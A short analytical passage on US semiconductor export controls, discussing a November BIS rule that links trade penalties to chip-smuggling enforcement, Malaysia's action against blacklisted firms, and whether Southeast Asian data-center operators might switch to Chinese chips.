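Rasgon worried that Washington would use chips to win trade disputes. Under the November rule, Washington could do the reverse and use trade measures to enforce its chip controls, since BIS lists import restrictions among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's quick action against the blacklisted companies is consistent with taking such threats seriously, although it had its own reasons to act against smuggling. Its response is not evidence that US officials would have held up a French license over a digital tax.

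Martindale's forecast about suppliers also has some indirect support. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert, told Yicai Global that he expects operators in Southeast Asia to find customers outside China or turn to other chips, including Chinese ones, which he thinks still need time to mature. But the pressure in November came from limits on whom operators could serve, so an operator that switches to Huawei chips to keep its Chinese customers has a different reason for switching than a German company that wants to avoid investing in Texas.
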